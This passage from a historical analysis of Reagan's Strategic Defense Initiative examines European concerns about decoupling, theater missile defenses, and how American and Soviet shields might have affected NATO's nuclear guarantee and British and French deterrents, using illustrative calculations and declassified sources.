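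There was also disagreement over whether the airfields needed such a defense. According to The Press' *New missile threat* (1986), a leaked report by the West German general Wolfgang Altenburg warned in July 1986 that non-nuclear warheads for the SS-21 and SS-23 would let the Soviet Union knock out airfields and command centers in a surprise attack. An analysis from the Washington Institute cites a calculation that three SS-23s could temporarily close an American air base in Germany. Advocates of the defense feared that missiles would close NATO's runways for an hour and that bombers would then close them for a week.

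The Federation of American Scientists thought this threat exaggerated. It counted fewer than 750 Soviet short- and medium-range launchers in Europe, and an expert told it that Soviet planners assigned an average of six warheads to each target. A first salvo would then have covered at most 125 targets, and reloading was slow. The alternative to interceptors was passive defense, which means hardening shelters, dispersing aircraft, hiding equipment and preparing to repair runways quickly. These measures also help against bombers, which Patriot's critics regarded as the larger danger. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 1985 that passive measures would make NATO's bases safe from these missiles without any interceptors. By late 1986 he was advocating interceptors, and the Federation suspected that he had changed his mind because interceptors would win European support for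 SDI.

### A European initiative or better air defense

Reiss (1992) writes in *Europe*, a chapter of his history of SDI, that Reagan's program at first "offered nothing specific to the Allies". In response, some Europeans proposed a European Defence Initiative in late 1985, which would have given Western Europe defenses of the same type as SDI. It was the most ambitious of the remedies and the only one meant to match the American program. It was less detailed than the plans for Patriot and similar weapons, so it is hard to say what it would have protected or cost.

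Manfred Wörner, the West German defense minister, dismissed SDI in 1983 as "absolute Zukunftsmusik", or pie in the sky. Two years later he was urging NATO to defend itself against Soviet missiles. Reiss calls him the main proponent of the European Defence Initiative. Hughes, who was at NATO headquarters at the time, writes that Wörner made it clear in the spring of 1986 that he did not accept the idea. The two accounts may differ mostly over the label. Wörner promoted extended air defense in NATO, which would have added the ability to hit ballistic missiles to the alliance's existing air defenses. It was meant to protect the same military sites as Patriot, mainly from conventional warheads. NATO would still deter nuclear attack by threatening retaliation.

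Wörner insisted on keeping this work apart from SDI, so that NATO could go ahead even if the United States never deployed a shield and so that the quarrel over SDI would not stop it. Some Americans hoped instead to link the two. Hoffman's 1983 study had recommended missile defenses in Europe as a step toward the full program. It argued that they would reduce allied anxieties and avoid trouble with the ABM Treaty, and that the same technologies might later help defend the United States. James Woolsey, an American defense specialist, suggested in 1985 that building European defenses jointly would calm the fear of a Fortress America.

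In March 1986 a British minister said his department had commissioned no research on a missile defense for Western Europe, according to Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament. When Britain did join NATO's studies of such defenses, an MP asked for an assurance that the interest in them would not become a "stalking horse" for SDI (Hansard, *NATO Missile Systems*).

### Why Europe got no counterpart to SDI

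NATO had already refused a missile defense once. In April 1968 its Nuclear Planning Group decided that a system based in Europe would cost too much, would not be fully effective, and might get in the way of arms talks between the superpowers. Writing in 1982, Yost expected any new proposal to meet six obstacles:

- Technology: Europeans assumed that missile defense had failed at long range and would be harder still at short range.
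- Soviet countermeasures: NATO had at most about 300 military installations worth a nuclear weapon, and one estimate gave the Soviet Union ten SS-20 warheads for each.
- Alliance unity: governments would quarrel over which places to protect.
- Military purpose: to many Europeans, a defense of missile bases and command posts looked like preparation for fighting a nuclear war.
- NATO's own new missiles: governments struggling to deploy these did not want another controversy, and opponents could ask why NATO needed them if it could shoot down SS-20s.
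- Arms control: the ABM Treaty did not limit defenses against shorter-range missiles, but the better such a defense worked, the more it would resemble a forbidden one.

Hits like the one in New Mexico weakened the technical objection, but the others remained. Money became a larger obstacle than Yost had allowed. The allies had promised in 1984 to strengthen their conventional forces, and Hughes reports that some told Washington they would have nothing left for missile defenses. In the summer of 1986 NATO's defense ministers approved the drafting of guidelines for developing ATBMs, and the SDI Organization paid seven groups of companies to study how a European system might be designed. Congress set aside $50 million of the 1987 SDI budget, one six-hundredth of the $30 billion estimate, to develop one jointly with the allies. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *European Missile Defenses*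 describes considerable turmoil within NATO over whether Europe needed such defenses at all, and against what threat.

Arms control then removed most of the missiles in question. In 1987 the superpowers negotiated over a "double zero", a ban on two classes of missile with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,000 miles, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense* explains. The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December eliminated the SS-20, SS-22 and SS-23, along with the American missiles NATO had deployed in response. It did not cover the SS-21, nuclear artillery or aircraft. West German ministers had at first objected to the double zero because their country, on the border with the Warsaw Pact, would be the ally most exposed to the remaining weapons.

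## The argument that a protected America would be a more dependable ally

By the end of 1987 Western Europe had little prospect of a missile shield of its own, so any shield that came out of SDI would mainly have protected Americans. Some supporters of the program thought Europeans should welcome it anyway. They were concerned about self-deterrence, a president's reluctance to keep a promise to defend Europe when doing so could lead to the destruction of American cities. They argued that a shield would make the promise less dangerous to keep, and therefore easier to believe.

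In 1984 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, told a congressional subcommittee that an unnamed European defense minister had made this argument plainly to his NATO colleagues, in a remark that Hamm reprints. The minister reminded his colleagues that they had been questioning the American commitment for years. He said that a strategic defense would make the Americans much more willing to use nuclear weapons for Europe, because they would not be putting themselves at risk. He wanted the United States to have one "even if it could not protect Europe".

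Perle supported SDI and had reason to pass on a European endorsement, and an anonymous remark at second hand is poor evidence of what allied governments thought. But the minister stated the argument well, because he accepted the very inequality that other Europeans complained about. Set out in steps, his argument runs:

1. The Soviet leadership doubts the American promise because keeping it could cost the United States its cities.
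2. A shield reduces the damage that Soviet missiles could do to those cities.
3. A president with less to lose is more willing to use nuclear weapons for an ally.
4. The Soviet leadership sees this and has more to fear from attacking Europe.
5. So Europe is safer, even if the shield does not cover it.

People who feared decoupling disputed the third step, because they doubted that a president would use this safety for Europe's benefit.

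### Why a president might hold back

A president could fail Europe without renouncing the nuclear guarantee. If Soviet armies were advancing through Germany, he might keep putting off a nuclear strike until it was too late to matter. Flexible response gave him smaller options, such as firing a few long-range missiles at selected targets, but Yost questioned their value while the United States had no defense. Yost thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly reply with nuclear weapons, so a president might refuse a small strike for the same reason as a large one.

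*Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security* (Hoffman, 1983), the summary of the policy study Hoffman led after Reagan's speech, observed that the Soviet Union was willing and able to match or exceed increases in American missiles. It concluded that more offensive weapons alone might not preserve European confidence in the American guarantee. A defense was attractive because it would reduce the damage a president had to fear from a Soviet attack when deciding whether to defend Europe.

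### Gray's thick shield

Colin Gray, the strategist who had criticized proposals for a thin defense, made the most ambitious version of this argument in 1981. He wanted a "truly serious" defense in several layers, which he expected to "reduce American self-deterrence" and so make the American guarantee to Europe more credible. He thought that without such a defense, a threat to use American long-range forces on Europe's behalf was unconvincing, and the forces would be of little use if the threat failed to deter an attack.

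In the larger strategy Yost describes, American missiles would strike Soviet military targets while the shield limited the damage from the reply. The United States could then come out ahead at every level of violence, which strategists call escalation dominance, and Soviet leaders would have no believable plan for winning. A president could honor the guarantee even if that meant using nuclear weapons first. Yost found this strategy compelling and logically consistent, but he expected most West Europeans to reject its premises. They assumed that a reliable population defense was impossible and that a competition in defenses would be expensive and dangerous.

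They also disagreed with Gray about whether self-deterrence was a fault. Yost expected many Europeans to see it as a proper control on American power, and to see a thick shield as a move toward a first-strike posture. A president who feels free to use nuclear weapons to defend Germany may also feel free to use them in a crisis that Germans would rather settle by negotiation. Gray's shield might have made Europeans less afraid of being abandoned only by making them more afraid of being drawn into a war they didn't want.

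The larger problem was that nobody knew how to build such a defense. Even Perle told WGBH that Reagan's goal could not be reached in the near future, "if it can ever be realized". The minister's argument depended on Americans no longer "putting themselves at risk", but no defense then in prospect could have assured them of that.

### Stopping a few warheads

A thin shield would have been easier to build than a full one, but it would not have made Americans safe, so its supporters had to show that it could still help Europe. Johan Holst had suggested a way in 1969. A Soviet leader might threaten to destroy one American target, or actually destroy it, to frighten the United States into giving way in a crisis over Europe. Holst thought that defending the American population could make such blackmail less likely to succeed. Hamm quotes him in support of SDI but admits in a note that Holst had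 been somewhat critical of the program. In the same 1969 essay, Holst also thought that defenses on both sides might, on balance, weaken the American guarantee to Europe. His point about blackmail is more persuasive because he was not promoting a missile defense, but he did not reach Hamm's conclusion.

Jan Lodal's thin shield, meant to rule out a small Soviet reply to American battlefield nuclear weapons, relied on the same kind of protection. Lodal expected the more credible guarantee to make Soviet leaders less likely to start even a conventional war in Europe. He conceded that the allies would call the scheme decoupling, but he still judged it "healthy for the alliance". "No possible strategy can fully satisfy the European countries," he wrote. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, also expected Europeans to resist missile defense, and said more bluntly that they "are sensible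 people when they're forced to be sensible".

Lodal's concession matters more than he allowed. His shield would have made a president more willing to fire the weapons that would explode in Germany, but not much more willing to fire long-range missiles at the Soviet Union, since a full Soviet reply would still have destroyed the United States. A Soviet general planning an invasion might well have found the new threat more convincing, and in that sense Lodal was right. But if the Soviets had invaded anyway, the president would have been more likely to fight the kind of war West Germans most dreaded.

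Hoffman's team applied similar reasoning to a more specific danger. In a European war, the Soviet Union would want to stop American troops and supplies from crossing the Atlantic. It might do this with a limited nuclear attack on their arrival points in Europe and a few of their departure points in the United States. If America were undefended, a very small number of missiles would be enough, and a Soviet leader might hope that such a small attack would not bring massive retaliation. A moderately effective shield would force him to fire many more, so he could no longer expect both to hit his targets and to keep the war limited.

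In this version of the argument, the shield would help Europe by protecting the reinforcements, even if the president became no braver. It assumes that Soviet leaders would consider small nuclear strikes on America. Gray thought this out of character for them, and Hoffman's team admitted that Moscow might find any such strike too risky. If the argument holds, it also involves a trade-off that the team did not discuss. If the shield ruled out a small attack on America, Soviet leaders might decide not to attack it at all. Europe would get its reinforcements, but the American homeland would be further from the war, which is what people who feared decoupling wanted to avoid.

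### What a leaky shield could protect

Hoffman's team defended imperfect shields with simple arithmetic. If a shield has four layers and each stops only half of the warheads that reach it, about 6 percent get through. If the Soviet Union aimed 5,000 warheads at American cities, about 300 would arrive, and the team acknowledged that these could destroy a very large part of urban America.

An attack on military targets would be much harder. Soviet planners would need to destroy particular command posts and missile silos, and each warhead would have only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving. If they fired 30 at one target, the chance that at least one got through would be about 86 percent. Hoffman's team gave 30 as the minimum and thought the planners would want two or three times as many to be confident. At 60 warheads per target, 5,000 warheads would cover only 83 targets, and a serious attack on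 American forces would have to hit hundreds. The calculation assumes that the attack does not exhaust the interceptors and that Soviet planners do not know which targets the defenders will protect most heavily.

Perle used the same reasoning when he told WGBH that a defense stopping half the missiles would defeat an attack meant to destroy America's ability to retaliate. The few Europeans who defended American missile defense around 1970 also tended to value it for protecting retaliatory forces. Yost gives the example of the British writer Elizabeth Young, who thought it might promote coupling by keeping those forces safe.

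The arithmetic supports defending missiles and command posts much better than it supports the minister's argument. A leaky shield could keep a Soviet first strike from disarming the United States, which would ensure that a president could retaliate for an attack on Europe. It would do little about self-deterrence, because a president facing 300 warheads on their way to American cities would have almost as much reason to hold back as one facing 5,000. Hoffman's team thought partial defenses could "help to reassure our allies", but the allies doubted a president's willingness to act, and the team's calculations showed little about that.

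### When a bolder patron makes a crisis worse

In a 1984 article called "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad", the American political scientist Charles Glaser asked whether Americans should want missile defenses even if they worked. A country's safety depends on how likely war is as well as on how much damage it would do, and Glaser argued that effective defenses might make war more likely. If both superpowers were safe from nuclear attack, the fear of nuclear war would do less to keep them from fighting a conventional one. Each would also worry that the other was about to find a way through its defenses. A conventional war between them was most likely to be fought in Germany, so America's European allies had even more reason than Americans to care about Glaser's argument.

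The case for a shield became easier to make after the Cold War, because its supporters now worried about enemies that might have a handful of long-range missiles instead of thousands. Margaret Thatcher (1998), the British prime minister during the SDI dispute, asked in her *Speech to the National Institute for Public Policy in Washington D.C.* whether Washington would "even contemplate a military response" if a state that could hit New York took over a Middle Eastern ally. She wanted the shield to cover the allies too.

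Some analysts still make this argument. In a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Costlow and Soofer (2023) called for larger homeland defenses to make American deterrence more credible, without "forever chasing" an impenetrable shield. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article from the U.S. Air Force's Air University, examines Golden Dome, the homeland defense for which President Trump ordered plans in January 2025. It says the system may support extended deterrence but warns that Golden Dome could also undermine the mutual vulnerability between America and its strongest rivals.

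Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter (2001) later observed that American interests in regional disputes are generally not truly vital, which makes it hard to justify policies that raise the chance of an attack on American cities. This is a warning about what a president might do if he trusted missile defense too much.

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) showed that a shield could increase the danger even if nobody overestimated how well it worked. He used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study a crisis between the United States and a small nuclear state. He started from Thomas Schelling's account of brinkmanship, in which neither government would deliberately start a nuclear war, but each can prolong a confrontation that might get out of hand, hoping the other will give up first.

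Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to win. Suppose winning is worth *w*, backing down costs *s*, and a nuclear strike costs *d*. Running a risk *r* is then worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* on average. The state prefers this to backing down as long as *r* is no more than

(*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

A shield that prevents a share *e* of the damage replaces *d* with (1 − *e*)*d* and so raises the limit. With invented values of 10 for *w*, 0 for *s* and 90 for *d*, resolve is 10 percent without a shield, 18 percent if the shield prevents half the damage and 53 percent if it prevents nine-tenths. Most of the gain therefore comes only when the shield is very good.

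The crisis resembles an auction in which the two governments bid with risk instead of money. The one willing to accept more risk wins, but both run the risk at which the loser gives up. If both know which has more resolve, the one with less gives way at the start, because it would otherwise run a risk for nothing. If they are unsure, each may go on in the hope of winning. In Powell's example, a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because bidding higher improves its chances of winning without making victory certain.

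Powell found, as the minister would have expected, that a shield makes the United States more likely to intervene and its opponent more likely to back down, though both effects were small unless the shield was very good. He also found that a shield could raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. When the opponent clearly has more resolve, an undefended United States does not push the crisis far. A mediocre shield raises American resolve enough to make the contest closer, and therefore more dangerous. In his calculations, the risk keeps rising until the shield is very effective, and it drops below its original level only when the shield is virtually flawless. Even the chance that a warhead will get through and hit America rises at first. The United States still comes out ahead on average because it wins more often.

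The performance experts expected at the time left much room for this problem. The American system's reported design goal was 95 percent effectiveness against a small attack. Powell notes that William Perry, a former defense secretary, thought 80 to 90 percent was possible on a test range and much less in actual use.

Powell was not modeling the Soviet Union, and his game has no ally, so the result applies only loosely to Cold War Europe. It is still a problem for Gray's argument. Gray wanted a shield because he thought the guarantee was weak, which in Powell's terms means that the Soviet Union might have more resolve in a crisis over Europe. In that situation, a mediocre shield adds to the danger. If the United States already had clearly more resolve, a shield would make the balance of resolve even clearer and reduce the danger, but Europe would hardly need it. In either case, an ally outside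 the shield would face the same crisis without the protection that had made the United States bolder.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation can show when a shield makes a patron more dependable and when it makes one less dependable. The example and its numbers are invented for this report.

Suppose a patron can save its ally by fighting. Let *V* be what the ally is worth to the patron, *C* the ordinary cost of fighting, and *L* the loss that a nuclear attack would cause in the patron's homeland. The chance of that attack is *p* if the patron fights and *q* if it stands aside. A shield prevents a share *e* of the loss. Fighting is worth *V* − *C* − *pL*(1 − *e*), and standing aside is worth −*qL*(1 − *e*). The patron therefore fights if

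*V* − *C* + (*q* − *p*)*L*(1 − *e*) > 0.

Now take two patrons. Both value the ally at 20 and would lose 100 in a nuclear attack.

The loyal patron's ordinary losses from fighting are 5, so the ally is worth a conventional war to it. But fighting raises the chance of a nuclear attack on its homeland from 10 to 40 percent. The self-protecting patron's ordinary losses are 25, more than the ally is worth to it, but it has another reason to fight. The enemy would be more dangerous after a victory, so this patron's chance of suffering a nuclear attack is 30 percent if it fights and 40 percent if it stands aside.

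| Share of loss the shield prevents (*e*) | Loyal patron: gain from fighting | Self-protecting patron: gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | +5 |
| 0.25 | −7.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | +15 | −5 |

Both patrons change their behavior once the shield prevents half the loss. The loyal patron, which had stood aside out of fear for its homeland, now fights because it always wanted to save the ally. The self-protecting patron had been willing to fight to keep the enemy away from its own cities, but it now stands aside because the shield protects those cities and it no longer has enough reason to go to war.

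As *e* approaches 1, the nuclear term disappears and only *V* − *C* remains, so a patron with a perfect shield has to decide only whether the ally is worth an ordinary war. If it is, no shield would make the patron stay out of a war it would otherwise have fought. If it is not, a shield can weaken the patron's promise, but only if the patron would have fought mainly to protect itself. A patron that neither values the ally enough nor gains safety by fighting would stand aside with or without a shield.

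The minister was thinking of a loyal patron, and he was probably right about the decision a president would face in the middle of a European war. Fighting the Soviet army in Germany would almost certainly have put American cities in more immediate danger than staying out, so a shield could have made a president more willing to fight. The self-protecting patron fits peacetime better. The United States kept troops in Europe partly because a Soviet Union in control of the continent would have threatened Americans more. A good shield would have weakened that reason, and Congress might have been less willing to pay for the troops.

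Even a loyal patron might need a much better shield than the table implies. If it had to fire long-range missiles to save its ally, the chance of a nuclear reply might be 90 percent instead of 40. With the other numbers unchanged, it would intervene only if the shield prevented more than 81 percent of the loss. Because *e* measures the damage prevented, reaching that level is harder than stopping the same share of warheads. Hoffman's four-layer defense would stop 94 percent of 5,000 warheads, yet the remaining 300 could do most of the harm. Powell quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former adviser, as writing in 1969 that a decision that brought even one bomb down on one American city would be a "catastrophic blunder". For a president who thought like Bundy, only a nearly perfect shield would affect the decision much.

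The example describes what the patron would do, but deterrence depends on what the enemy expects it to do. Hoffman's team thought Soviet leaders had more faith in missile defenses than Americans did. If so, a poor shield might have made the American guarantee more credible to Moscow without making Washington any more willing to fight. Conversely, a patron might become more willing to fight while the enemy still expected it to stay out, which could start a war by mistake. The example also keeps the chances *p* and *q* fixed, although a patron that feels safer may push harder in a crisis and raise them, as in Powell's model.

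The formula leaves out the ally's own losses. West Germany could have been destroyed in a war that the United States fought faithfully to the end, and a German might reasonably have preferred a protector that hesitated. Allies with no shield might also hesitate, refusing the use of their bases or pressing the president to settle just when a protected America was ready to act for them. Thatcher asked whether a president would even bother to seek common action if the enemy's missiles could strike London, Paris or Bonn.

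Finally, only the patron in the example has a shield. A Soviet defense would have reduced the damage American missiles could do to the Soviet Union, so a president's new willingness to fire them would have been worth less to Europe.

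## What a Soviet shield would have done to the guarantee and to British and French forces

Many Europeans expected the Soviet Union to answer an American shield with one of its own, and some thought the Soviet shield would be the bigger problem. It would have made it harder for American missiles to strike Soviet territory on Europe's behalf. It would also have threatened the much smaller British and French nuclear forces, Western Europe's main insurance against a failure of the American guarantee. Hamm, who argued for SDI, acknowledged that this fear went back to the late 1960s.

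### Four ways the shields might have arrived

A Soviet leader thinking of invading West Germany had to consider how likely the president was to fire long-range missiles and how much damage they would do. An American shield might make the president more likely to fire by making him safer, while a Soviet shield would reduce the damage. Multiplying the likelihood by the damage gives a rough measure of how much the threat deters. The invented figures below assume that, without shields, the president has a 5 percent chance of firing and the missiles would do 100 units of damage. An American shield doubles the chance, and a Soviet shield halves the damage.

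| Who has a shield | Chance that the president fires | Damage to the Soviet Union | Expected Soviet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Only the United States | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Only the Soviet Union | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Both, the Soviet Union first | 5%, later 10% | 50 | 2.5, later 5 |
| Both, in step by agreement | 10% | 50 | 5 |

Europe does best if only the United States has a shield, the case the European minister quoted by Perle had in mind. Few people expected the United States to remain the only country with one. According to *Nuclear Divergence between Britain and the United States*, a study of declassified papers, Thatcher thought the Soviet Union would either build its own defenses or build enough missiles to overwhelm the American defenses. More missiles would leave the United States as exposed as before, and the gain shown in the table would disappear.

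Europe does worst if only the Soviet Union has a shield. American cities would still be open to attack, and a strike on Europe's behalf would achieve less, so a president would probably be even less willing to order one than the table assumes. SDI's supporters used this scenario in their arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* accused the Soviet Union of opposing only the American program while spending heavily on its own defenses. In 1982 Yost thought the Soviet Union might be better placed than the United States to deploy an effective system quickly. It had kept its defenses around Moscow and was improving anti-aircraft missiles that it might adapt, whereas the United States had shut down its only site in the mid-1970s. The British government disliked Reagan's larger aims but accepted the need for American research because it knew the Soviet Union was working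 on similar technologies.

If both countries had built shields at different speeds, the value of the guarantee would have changed from year to year, and there would have been a new danger of a first strike during construction. British officials feared that the Soviet Union might attack before the American shield was finished. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig's study based on Soviet documents, quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders would value their defenses mainly against retaliation already weakened by a Soviet first strike. Reagan had acknowledged a similar worry about his own proposal. With two half-built shields, each government would have had reason to suspect the other of planning to strike first.

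An agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to build defenses together could have reduced that danger. Some American advocates also hoped it would allow deep cuts in missiles, because a few missiles hidden in violation of a treaty would matter less if both countries had shields. Yost found that Europeans doubted any cuts would follow. Even with cuts, the table shows Europe no better off than when neither country had a shield.

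Very good shields on both sides would have been worse for Europe. If a Soviet shield had cut the damage from an American strike from 100 to 1, the Soviet Union's expected loss could not have exceeded 1, even if the president had been certain to fire. Europe would then have had to rely on conventional forces, and Yost noted that NATO governments were already struggling to raise defense spending by 3 percent a year. An agreement to defend only missile silos would have avoided most of this, since Soviet cities would have stayed open to attack.

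The table also assumes that a shield makes the president bolder. People who feared decoupling denied this. If the chance that the president fires stays at 5 percent, the expected Soviet loss is 2.5 whether both sides have equally good shields or only the Soviet Union has one. In their view, an American shield could not make up for what Europe would lose from a Soviet one.

### Why small strikes would fail first

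A real shield would have a limited number of interceptors, so it would stop a larger share of a small attack than of a large one. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 interceptors, all able to reach the area under attack, and each has an even chance of destroying a warhead. If the United States fires ten warheads, the defenders can send ten interceptors at each, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through is only about 1 percent. If the United States fires 5,000, the defenders stop about 50 and 4,950 get through.

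This was awkward for NATO because flexible response relied on small strikes. With the shield in the example, the defenders could send two interceptors at each warhead, and one warhead in four would survive. To land about a dozen, a president would have to fire about 50, without being sure which would get through. Soviet commanders would see 50 warheads coming and have to decide whether a general attack had begun. The president would know this when he gave the order, so the small strike meant to make the guarantee believable would have become a much larger and less believable one.

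Yost pointed out that this is the reverse of Lodal's case for a thin American defense, which was meant to force the Soviet Union to choose between a massive attack and none. But if both countries had built thin shields, and Gray was right about Soviet military style, the United States would have lost more, because NATO's strategy required the option of a limited attack and the Soviet Union was unlikely to launch one anyway.

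Europe might not have lost much from a Soviet shield. If self-deterrence already ruled out small strikes, as Yost suspected, the shield would have removed an option that existed mainly in theory. American engineers might also have found ways to get missiles through it. The missiles that NATO began to deploy in Europe in 1983 would have helped, because Soviet defenders would have faced low-flying cruise missiles and fast Pershing II ballistic missiles at the same time. The Pentagon expected the Pershing II to get through future Soviet defenses. But the 1987 treaty removed both types.

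### Small forces and the treaty that protected them

Britain and France could not hope to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear forces, so each threatened to do more harm than its conquest would be worth to Soviet leaders. Cities were the natural targets because they are large, cannot move and can be ruined by a single warhead. A small arsenal is enough for this threat if its warheads can reach their targets.

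Britain had about 200 warheads on American-made Polaris missiles in four submarines. It could count on having only one submarine at sea, so it might have had about 50 warheads to retaliate with after a surprise attack. The ABM Treaty left nearly every Soviet city except Moscow open to these warheads. It also gave Britain and France time to prepare, since the Soviet Union could not expand its defenses without renouncing the treaty or risking discovery. A senior French defense official, writing under a pseudonym in 1978, said that France's main guarantee was the watch the superpowers kept on each other. France had never signed the treaty, but it benefited from American efforts to enforce it.

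Britain still spent nearly £1 billion between 1973 and 1980 on Chevaline, a program to get its warheads past the defenses around Moscow. Soviet interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so one explosion might have destroyed several incoming warheads flying close together. Chevaline's designers hardened the British warheads against such explosions, made them separate early, and surrounded them with advanced decoys.

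Yost asked why Britain had gone to this expense when its target list included undefended dams, refineries, shipyards and nuclear reactors outside Moscow. He concluded that the government was guarding against future improvements in Soviet defenses. Moscow was also an important target because the people who would decide on war lived there.

The same concern influenced the 1980 decision to replace Polaris with Trident, another American missile. Official papers of that year said Chevaline would work into the 1990s but that Soviet research might eventually reduce confidence in it. Trident would carry more warheads over a longer range and so provide a margin of safety. After Reagan's speech, it seemed this margin might be gone before the first Trident submarine went to sea.

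Six days after the speech, British defense officials warned Thatcher's office that Soviet advances to match America's could have "profound consequences" for the British force, and that Britain's interest lay in deterring "at a minimum cost". In July 1984 her foreign affairs adviser, Percy Cradock, wrote that the Soviet Union would have to improve its defenses and that this would "degrade and eventually nullify" the British and French forces. That October, a calmer joint paper from her foreign and defense ministers said that Britain might overcome new Soviet defenses with another countermeasures program, but that the issue could start to affect the domestic debate over Trident. Thatcher therefore had to worry about paying for another program like Chevaline, and about critics asking why Britain was buying Trident if it might soon need such a program.

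The British government was careful about saying so in public because it was buying Trident from the country whose program it feared. Kolodziej (1985) noted in *SDI and British-French Nuclear Modernization Threats to Alliance Coherence, Cohesion, and Confidence* that Howe's critical speech of March 1985 left out the threat to British and French forces. American officials understood the problem anyway. When Thatcher urged Reagan to strengthen the ABM Treaty, they called her position "very understandable from the UK point of view" and connected it with Trident.

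### France's answers

In the late 1960s, when both superpowers seemed likely to build large defenses, some analysts predicted that a Soviet shield would deprive the new French force of all credibility. By 1980 French officials had a list of answers:

- More warheads: the new M4 submarine missile would carry six, and France could also build more missiles.
- Hardening: warheads and missiles would better withstand the nuclear explosions of Soviet interceptors.
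- Spacing: the warheads would fly far enough apart that no interceptor could destroy more than one.
- Cruise missiles: a defense against ballistic missiles would not stop these.

French engineers were also working on decoys. In public the government said it was ready for any Soviet defense, but the head of planning at the foreign ministry warned that revising the ABM Treaty even to protect missile silos would weaken the French nuclear force's technical credibility. France also could not keep adding submarines. The chief of staff of its armed forces said in 1981 that the country did not need more than seven or eight, a judgment that assumed Soviet defenses would stay within limits France could manage.

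France had rejected missile defenses on its territory in 1972 as expensive and probably ineffective. Yost thought there was another reason to refuse them, which was that a French system, or an American one in Europe, would have made it easier for the Soviet Union to justify building more of its own.

### How good a Soviet shield had to be

The strongest reply to these fears was that only a nearly perfect shield could have protected every Soviet city. If a British submarine fired 48 warheads and the defenses stopped 90 percent, about five would arrive. To bring the average number arriving down to one, the defenses would have to stop 98 percent, and even then there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one got through. Kolodziej assumed 14 warheads on each Trident missile, or 224 on a submarine, and the defenses would have to stop more than 99.5 percent of those to bring the average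 down to one. The defender would also have to protect every city, because the attacker could choose which ones to aim at.

*British and French Strategic Forces* (Wendt, 1986), a RAND paper, supports this reply. Britain could quickly put more warheads on its missiles. France could not expand as fast, but it was concentrating on decoys. Both countries could also use cruise missiles, choose different targets or attack the defenses. Wendt concluded that the Soviet Union would find it very difficult to defend effectively against these forces.

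But percentages are misleading when a defender has many interceptors and an attacker has few warheads. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 interceptors that could each defend any city and had an even chance of a hit. They would stop only about 500 warheads in an American attack with 5,000. Against 48 British warheads, the Soviet Union could fire 20 interceptors at each one, and almost certainly none would get through. Of the 592 strategic warheads that Kolodziej expected France to have by the mid-1990s, about 190 would get through if France could fire them all. Kolodziej was therefore right that a shield too weak to stop the United States might still be attractive against its allies. The reply is convincing for the larger forces that Britain and France were planning, but weaker for Polaris, which depended heavily on Chevaline's decoys.

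The *Scientific American* article *Strategic nuclear forces of Britain and France* argued that a Soviet system might have little effect on the two countries' forces at first but could eventually nullify them. At the same time, SDI could decouple Europe from America and so make the British and French feel they needed those forces more.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union completed its first defenses around Moscow, known in the West as Galosh, in the early 1970s. Their replacement, the A-135, performed so badly in early tests that the military asked for more work. It entered experimental service in December 1989 and regular service in 1995. Podvig's *Missile defense in Russia* (2017) reports a Soviet estimate that the whole system could intercept only one or two intercontinental missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile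 (ABM) System*, a Pentagon official told Congress in 1987 that a small number of Minuteman missiles with good decoys could get through the Moscow defenses. Britain probably spent more than it needed to on overcoming these defenses, though its planners in the 1970s had no Soviet estimates to consult.

A radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, caused more alarm. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also track warheads for interceptors to hit. American intelligence spotted this radar, housed in two ten-story buildings, in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* put it almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border it faced. Perle said such radars were the foundation of any nationwide defense. CIA officials thought the Krasnoyarsk radar could provide early warning,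 though its data could also feed a missile defense, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). If an enemy could easily destroy it, it would have been a poor basis for a national shield.

Michael Heseltine, the British defense secretary, told Thatcher in 1985 that his experts could not tell whether the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He suspected that the Americans were using the accusation to prepare NATO for defenses of their own. The Americans were right about the radar. In a note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev admitted that it contradicted the treaty, although his government was telling the Americans that it was for tracking objects in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that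 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation in October 1989.

Perle's explanation of the radar's purpose has held up less well. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, shows that the radar was part of an early-warning network the government approved in 1979 and was meant to close a gap in coverage to the northeast. The only American missiles that could have come through the gap were on submarines in the Pacific, and they were unsuited to a disarming first strike. The Soviet Union broke the treaty to complete its warning system but never finished the radar.

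Europeans who predicted a Soviet reply to SDI were partly right. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a large research effort on ground- and space-based defenses, including successors to the A-135, to have the technology ready by 1995 if the country decided to deploy it. Podvig found that many of the projects were older than SDI and that the defense industry had used SDI to win money for them. Soviet studies then concluded that robust protection of the country or its main cities was essentially impossible. By 1987 the leadership was more interested in cheaper ways to defeat an American shield, such as faster-burning rockets, better decoys and anti-satellite weapons. It kept most of these measures as contingency plans, partly in case the United States left the ABM Treaty.

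## What the allied governments did, 1983 to 1989

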